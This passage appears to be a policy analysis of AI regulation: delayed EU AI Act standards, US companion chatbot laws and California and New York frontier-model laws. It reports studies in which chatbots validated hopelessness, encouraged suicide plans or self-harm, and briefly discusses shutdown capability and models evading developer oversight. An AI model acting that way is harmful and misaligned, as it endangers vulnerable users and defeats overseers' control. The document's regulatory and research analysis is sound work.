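CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards. In June 2025, the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

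Some of the drafts also had serious weaknesses. The European Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on managing AI. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because the two texts use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims.

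The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or by final dates in 2027 and 2028 even if they were not (Niestadt 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

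SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the link to the standards because its members would depend on them. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

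Lawmakers chose fixed dates for the high-risk duties, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

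A fixed date lets companies plan and stops a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

### One standard cited, the rest in draft

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the stage each main draft had reached in July 2026. Since then, only the quality management standard has appeared in the Official Journal, and the others were still in development as of October. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

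| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
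| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; comments under review in July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Public consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Public consultation expected in September |

None of these titles includes human oversight, accuracy or robustness. JTC 21 planned to cover human oversight in the same document as logging, and to put accuracy and robustness in a second part, which was not on the Danish list. The duties that most directly concern an AI system's behaviour therefore still have no finished standard.

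The finished standard, EN 18286, governs how a company operates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to the sales page of BSI, the British standards body (*BS EN 18286:2026*, 2026), it covers how they manage suppliers, change their systems and report serious incidents. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management duty, but that presumption doesn't extend to the accuracy of its products, such as recruitment software.

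The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Chrysler court demanded something similar of US vehicle standards. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That is hard to reconcile with a management standard, although the Act calls for one. To meet the checklist, a standard on human oversight would need something like the trial with 100 wrongly rejected applicants.

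Several standards may not arrive until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv. EN 18286 became usable for the presumption on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). If the Commission takes as long over the others, a standard adopted in April would become usable in the same way in July 2027. Companies would then have less than five months to adapt their products and records before the first high-risk duties apply.

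### The unused fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. But it may do this only where it has cited no harmonised standard for the requirement and doesn't expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

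A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity. One that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to depart from than standards. The Commission already has a similar power under medical device law, and has used it for coloured contact lenses and other products that have no medical purpose but carry risks similar to those of medical devices.

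Two missed deadlines satisfy one of Article 41's conditions for adopting common specifications. But the European Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any for AI, because it valued the consensus that committees build between industry and other groups. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile it was considering guidance, and CADE describes plans for non-binding guidelines to cover the gap.

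Guidelines would help a recruitment software company work out what authorities expect, but following them would not give it a presumption of conformity. The same is true of the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission relies on that code and has not requested standards for these models.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 for a January 2025 report. It found that 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, according to Euronews (2025). Together they made up 55% of the committee, while civil society had 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

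The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may measure different things, since one counts committee members and the other comes from a survey of the working groups. Some "independents" might also be consultants. Outsiders can't easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a password-protected platform, and the membership list there shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

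A headcount is a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

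The difference in resources between these organisations and large AI companies is harder to dismiss. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, which must cover standards work on all subjects. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. A large AI company can more easily spare a specialist for several years of meetings.

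### Questions of rights

The other main criticism is that JTC 21 has to make value judgements. Engineers can measure how much radiation kills a microbe, but not how large a gap in accuracy between men and women is acceptable. If the committee writes a maximum gap into a harmonised standard, it will in practice be deciding how much unequal treatment the law allows.

The Ombudsman similarly said, when she opened her inquiry, that the committee would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones, because the Commission had asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Commission (2025) had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might look like a new challenge. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls the standardisation system "ill-equipped"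 for newer problems such as AI's risks to consumers, although it has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed that the Commission use common specifications for concerns about rights and safety that the standards fail to address. It also proposed a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. That would suit Article 15 well, because a public body could publish tests for recruitment software without first persuading a committee of the companies that sell it. The public body would still have to choose a pass mark for each benchmark and justify its choice.

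In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) see an important role for standards in encouraging best practice, which is a more modest role than EU law gives them. For example, a standards committee can recommend that companies measure accuracy separately for men and women without deciding how large a gap the law permits.

### When a standard becomes part of the law

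Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as private documents. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), was a dispute over crushed stone that an Irish supplier had sold for a building in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, which the Court held it could interpret because the standard formed part of EU law. The Court also relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

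Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them. That should now include EN 18286, although DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells its edition from €149.80. A large provider could easily afford this, but an applicant rejected by the software should not have to pay to read the legal requirements for that software.

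The judgment does not clearly apply to the drafting stage. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing minutes and working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income from selling standards. A later letter from the European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), notes that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public consultation, but a reader who finds a maximum accuracy gap of ten percentage points in it can't look up who proposed that figure or what alternatives the committee rejected.

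### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory took these concerns to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In particular, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", which she found hard to reconcile with the case law.

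The Commission replied that the statement had been quoted incompletely. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the final standards, but said it could not interfere in their technical content. Several of its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as non-voting observers and explain what the Act requires. Once the Commission has cited a standard, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission may then have to restrict or withdraw the citation.

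It also defended industry's place on the committee. Companies have the technical knowledge needed to turn legal requirements into specifications, and they are the main users of those specifications. Applying the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret, because the committee could disclose experts' employers without losing any expertise.

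European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made suggestions for greater openness, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

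Standards for the AI Act have so far not been faster to produce than legislation, although the usual argument for standards is that committees can keep up with technology better than legislatures can. The Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in July 2024. The first standard took almost 41 months from the request to its citation in October 2026, while lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus in under eight months. Revising a finished standard may prove much quicker than writing the first edition, as it often is for medical devices. The comparison also slightly favours the legislature, which left the committee to work out the hardest numbers.

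### Bans that needed no standard

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, more than a year and a half before the Commission cited any standard under the Act.

The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate material without the consent of the person shown, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This "nudification" ban was not among the main changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025, but it has applied since 2 December 2026. The same package postponed the high-risk duties because their standards were missing.

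The difference is mainly in what an authority has to establish. To enforce Article 15 against a recruitment tool, it must decide how much accuracy is enough. An app that makes fake nude images of people from photographs without their consent is illegal however well it works, and the authority can prove the case with a few examples of the app's output.

A general-purpose image generator is a harder case. If users asked it for illegal images 50,000 times a month and it refused 9,999 out of every 10,000 of those requests, it would still produce five illegal images a month. Someone then has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and a standard way of testing them would help.

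## Companion chatbot laws: conversational behaviour written into statute

New York and California have passed laws on how companion chatbots, which carry on a personal relationship with the user, must talk. Neither state first asked a standards body to develop a test. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 243 is separate from SB 53, California's frontier-model law.

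### Why the legislatures did not wait

Deaths and lawsuits created much of the pressure for these laws. In 2024 a wrongful-death suit alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

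California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, less than nine months after its introduction on 30 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. By comparison, the EU's first AI Act standard took almost 41 months from request to citation. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes on the bill of 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly.

Character.AI also shows why safeguards left to the company are weaker than a statutory duty, which applies to whoever runs the service. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but when it went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could lift the restrictions.

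### Which chatbots, and which users

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants. A general assistant that people also confide in could therefore fall within the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the law could also cover a "study buddy" that gives students emotional support.

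New York's *General Business Law Section 1700* has a narrower definition. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about emotions therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

California's extra protections for minors apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is one. An operator that never asks users their age may not know which of them are minors. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 popular chatbots and found that only nine had any age verification, which could be as simple as entering a date of birth.

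### What a court could read off a transcript

| Behaviour | California | New York | What a time-stamped transcript could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to a machine | Known minors always; others only if a reasonable person would be misled | All users, at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough | Whether the notice appeared; "misled" needs a judgement |
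| Repeat the reminder | Known minors, at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | All users, at least every three hours | Almost everything |
| Respond to suicidal statements | A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service | A protocol of "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such statements, including a referral | Whether a referral followed a clear statement; it can't show how well the protocol works |
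| Limit sexual content | "Reasonable measures" to stop explicit images, or directly telling a known minor to engage in explicit conduct | No such duty | Whether the chatbot produced the content; "reasonable" needs a judgement |

Suppose a 15-year-old chats from 4 pm until 10.30 pm. California requires a reminder by 7 pm and another within three hours of the first, and anyone with the transcript can check for both. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) is just as easy to apply. The main uncertainty is whether a dinner break interrupts a "continuing" interaction, which neither law defines. An agency could settle that with a short regulation, but neither statute requires one to do so.

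California's limit on sexual content does not seem to cover written sexual role-play with a minor in which the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything.

A standard of quality matters most for the suicide protocol. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) prohibits providing a companion chatbot without one, and California also requires operators to publish details of their protocols online. A court can check that the document exists and that a referral followed the words "I have thought about killing myself". It will have more trouble deciding whether a referral should have followed "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up". Clinicians using the Columbia scale, a standard questionnaire for suicide risk, would classify this as a passive wish to be dead, the scale's lowest level. Neither statute specifies whether a chatbot must respond to it.

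SB 243 does rely on methods from outside the statute here, since it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't name one, though the Columbia scale is an obvious candidate. The clause is also among the reporting duties, so a company could argue that it governs only how operators count suicidal statements, not which ones the chatbot must detect.

Operators must send those reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous year and describe its protocols. The office can't calculate a failure rate from this, because 40,000 referrals could be the response to 41,000 suicidal statements or to 400,000. The Act limits the report to "only the information listed", so the office has no right under this section to the number of suicidal statements.

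### Who can sue

A Californian who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because of the potential damages. At $1,000 per violation, an operator that missed one reminder for each of 100,000 children would owe $100 million if every child could show an injury.

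That condition makes both kinds of duty awkward to enforce. A missed reminder is easy to prove but seldom causes a legally recognised injury. A suicide is clearly an injury, but the family may struggle to show that the protocol fell short, because the Act doesn't define a good protocol.

New York avoids the problem of injury by leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users have no right of their own to sue. Under New York State's *Section 1703* (2025), the attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. A year-long breach would cost at most about $5.5 million in penalties, a small sum for a large AI company.

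### Do the reminders help?

The reminder is the easiest duty to check, but there is little evidence that it helps. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that notice along with the chatbot's instructions and persuasive purpose.

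The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. The notice made no meaningful difference to this shift or to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, probably because at least 98% of each group, including the unlabelled one, knew they were talking to a machine. Learning the chatbot's purpose cut the shift to 6.3 points. The equivalent for a companion app might be a notice explaining how the operator profits from long conversations, which neither state requires.

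The experiment used short conversations about policy, so it can't show how a reminder affects a lonely person three hours into a chat. It does suggest that California's duty towards adults will rarely apply, because so few people seem to be misled.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may also do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and expect it not to judge them, so the reminder may not weaken their attachment. Reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't a person could deepen their isolation. In the worst case, the researchers suggest, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot.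 One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message.

This argument draws on earlier studies, not on a test of the statutory reminder. But the researchers want to find out when reminders should pause, and the statutes don't allow pauses. If a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts when the three-hour reminder is due, a Californian operator that knows the user's age must still deliver it. If the evidence grew stronger, a regulator could add an exception to a rule, but the legislature would have to amend the statute.

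Neither piece of research tested California's suggestion to take a break, which may be the more useful half of the message. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots and found accounts of comfort, emotional dependence and disrupted schoolwork. It recommends designing for "healthy disengagement" over the whole relationship, which would require much more than a notice every three hours.

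### Do the crisis referrals work?

Before the laws took effect, Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in crisis to test 25 chatbots, using one scenario each for suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Companion chatbots referred the user to a specific resource in only 5 of 45 conversations (11.1%), compared with 22 of 30 (73.3%) for general assistants.

A larger test found a similar gap. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Singapore's media regulator, ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. A separate AI model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and 82.9% for the general models.

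An AI judge also counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or encouraging a plan:

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, but this did not make its replies safe. A protocol that only detects suicidal statements and adds a helpline number could fail to prevent most of that harm. California's wording goes further, since the protocol must aim to prevent suicide content as well as make referrals.

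The Singapore results don't prove that anyone broke American law. The characters had Singaporean backgrounds and sometimes used local slang, and the apps may treat American users differently. The only judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's own chatbot. The drop from 11.1% to 5.4% also doesn't show that companion apps got worse after the laws, because the two studies used different apps and scripts.

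General-purpose chatbots almost always make a referral when the script is blunt. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Each chatbot had only 150 conversations, so by the rule of thumb used for school buses (three divided by the number of trials), even a perfect record is compatible with missing one suicidal user in 50.

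The simulated user then turned down help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

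It is hard to say which of these chatbots behaved best. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but once the user changed the subject it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it, a basic step in suicide-prevention training. Nepal and colleagues conclude that how persistent a chatbot should be is still unknown. A single referral would probably satisfy the referral clause in both states, so the clause doesn't distinguish between these chatbots.

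The researchers accessed the models directly, without a consumer app's extra instructions and filters, and used the same set of scripted refusals in every conversation. Real teenagers are often less direct. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer models respond better to explicit statements than older ones did. It also describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content from the chatbot 44% of the time. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Their answers can't be checked against transcripts, but the figure is high enough to make the lack of a denominator in California's reports a serious omission.

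### Twelve states, and some harder duties

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Hawaii's is already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Washington goes further and requires operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human, which can be checked from a transcript. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. This partly closes a gap in California's law, whose duties to minors apply only when the operator "knows" a user is a minor.

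Most of the later laws also require reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, such as offering points or rewards. An earlier version of SB 243 included a duty concerning rewards, according to a California Senate committee analysis, but the enacted text does not.

Oregon's law comes closest to addressing the problem that Nepal and colleagues studied. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator has to design using "clinical best practices and expertise". The intervention can therefore improve as clinicians learn more, without a new act. Clinicians have little evidence so far on what a chatbot should do at that point, so each operator will probably hire its own experts and reach its own answer.

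Connecticut's wording is much stricter. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The SELF DRIVE Act's "can" is too lenient about failures, but this wording may be too strict. A chatbot that has a harmful interaction once in a million conversations is still capable of one, and its maker can foresee that. Read literally, Connecticut's law might bar every current companion chatbot from serving minors. If courts interpret it less strictly, they will have to decide how rare harmful interactions must be.

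California has since added limits on chatbot sessions for children, as part of a package that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A New York State Senate bill proposed banning companion features considered unsafe for minors. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August that could fill in details the statute leaves open.

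### Suits under older laws, and the objections

Neither the New York law nor SB 243 appears to have led to a court ruling yet. The largest cases rely on general consumer-protection law instead. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misled consumers about its safety. Three of those states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have companion laws that don't take effect until 2027. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections suited to users' ages.

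The states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates. A judge who agreed would have to specify the required behaviour for one company, with no standard to copy. Florida had brought its own suit in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) expects that suit to guide other plaintiffs and show legislators which behaviours they might ban.

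Industry mainly complains about scope and cost. Crowell & Moring argue that SB 243 could expose the owner of a business tool with an incidental social use to lawsuits. This is a fair criticism of the law's definition of a companion chatbot, and New York's narrower definition largely avoids the problem. It is a weaker objection to the duties themselves, because a notice and a helpline number are cheap to provide.

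The constitutional objection could matter more. A federal executive order of December 2025 called for a task force to challenge state AI laws on free-speech and interstate-commerce grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Unlike an act of Congress, the order can't displace state law, so the task force would have to win in court. The reminders are probably the easiest duty to defend, since US courts tend to accept requirements to state a plain fact more readily than limits on what a speaker may say. Connecticut's list of forbidden interactions is more vulnerable to challenge. But a state may also have to show that the reminders serve a purpose, and research so far offers little evidence that they do.

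## California and New York on frontier models: from a required shutdown capability to published frameworks

In 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which addressed catastrophes that the largest AI models might cause. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a document stating how they will assess and limit severe risks from their strongest models. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

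### An off switch

SB 1047 mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown before it began training such a model. The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model itself if "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives under the developer's control, including unmodified copies.

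To comply, a developer would have needed an up-to-date list of every running copy, including training jobs, public services, versions tuned for customers, and the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that its staff used. It would also have needed a way to stop them that didn't rely on the model obeying an instruction, and someone with the authority to use it. If 20,000 copies were running and the stop order reached 99.9% of them, 20 would keep running. The bill set no time limit, requiring only that the developer be able to act "promptly", but an auditor could at least have timed a drill.

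Shutting down a model can also do harm, for instance if a hospital or power company depends on it, so the bill would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer's safety protocol would have had to describe in detail when it would order a shutdown, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the computing resources of any customer with enough computing power to train a covered model.

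### Copies on other people's computers

The dispute over copies concerned open-weight models. Their developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds. A developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to stop every copy would in effect have banned open release. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

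The words "controlled by a developer" meant that the shutdown requirement no longer applied to copies controlled by others. They also limited what the requirement could achieve, since the developer could not have shut down a copy run from stolen weights. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* argues that possible misrepresentations of the text influenced the final amendment.

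The developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives it did not control would not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But the definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy (one that someone has trained further) only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude nearly all fine-tuned copies, including a cheap one with its safeguards removed. The drafters presumably meant to count copies whose fine-tuning cost less than that.

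### Reasonable care and the veto

SB 1047 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court could have judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The standard could therefore have risen with industry practice, without a new act. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. In the letter, Sherman complained that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist". This was largely true, and developers would have had little guidance until the first court cases.

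Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but said a solution must be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes this passage from his message. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

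The objection about size is reasonable, but it concerns which models the law should cover, not whether a developer should be able to shut them down. SB 53, which Newsom did sign, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency. In July, proposed amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down and to undergo annual audits from 2030. The bill's final text includes neither requirement.

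The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches them
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
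5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure staff carry out the framework
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control.

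Standards appear only in the first item, which requires the developer to describe its approach to incorporating them. The developer could apparently write that it had considered a standard and adopted little of it. Unlike in the EU, following a standard brings no presumption of conformity, but the law also doesn't tie developers to an old edition of a standard.

A separate clause makes the framework binding. If a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The clause doesn't penalise a company for skipping a test it never promised. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague frameworks, although publication lets researchers and competitors see how little a company has promised. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments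 of catastrophic risk, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to make companies keep promises they have already made. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Critics focus on what California gave up, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

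### What New York dropped

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

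The June text barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops that ban, which was the act's only direct limit on how dangerous a model could be. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

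The amendments did little to make New York's act more specific, because they replaced much of its text with California's. New York may still get more detailed rules, since the act gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make regulations. The department might, for instance, specify what a capability threshold has to include. No California agency has a general power to specify what a framework must contain. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the models and companies covered, but only the legislature can adopt them.

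### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with duties in the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk.

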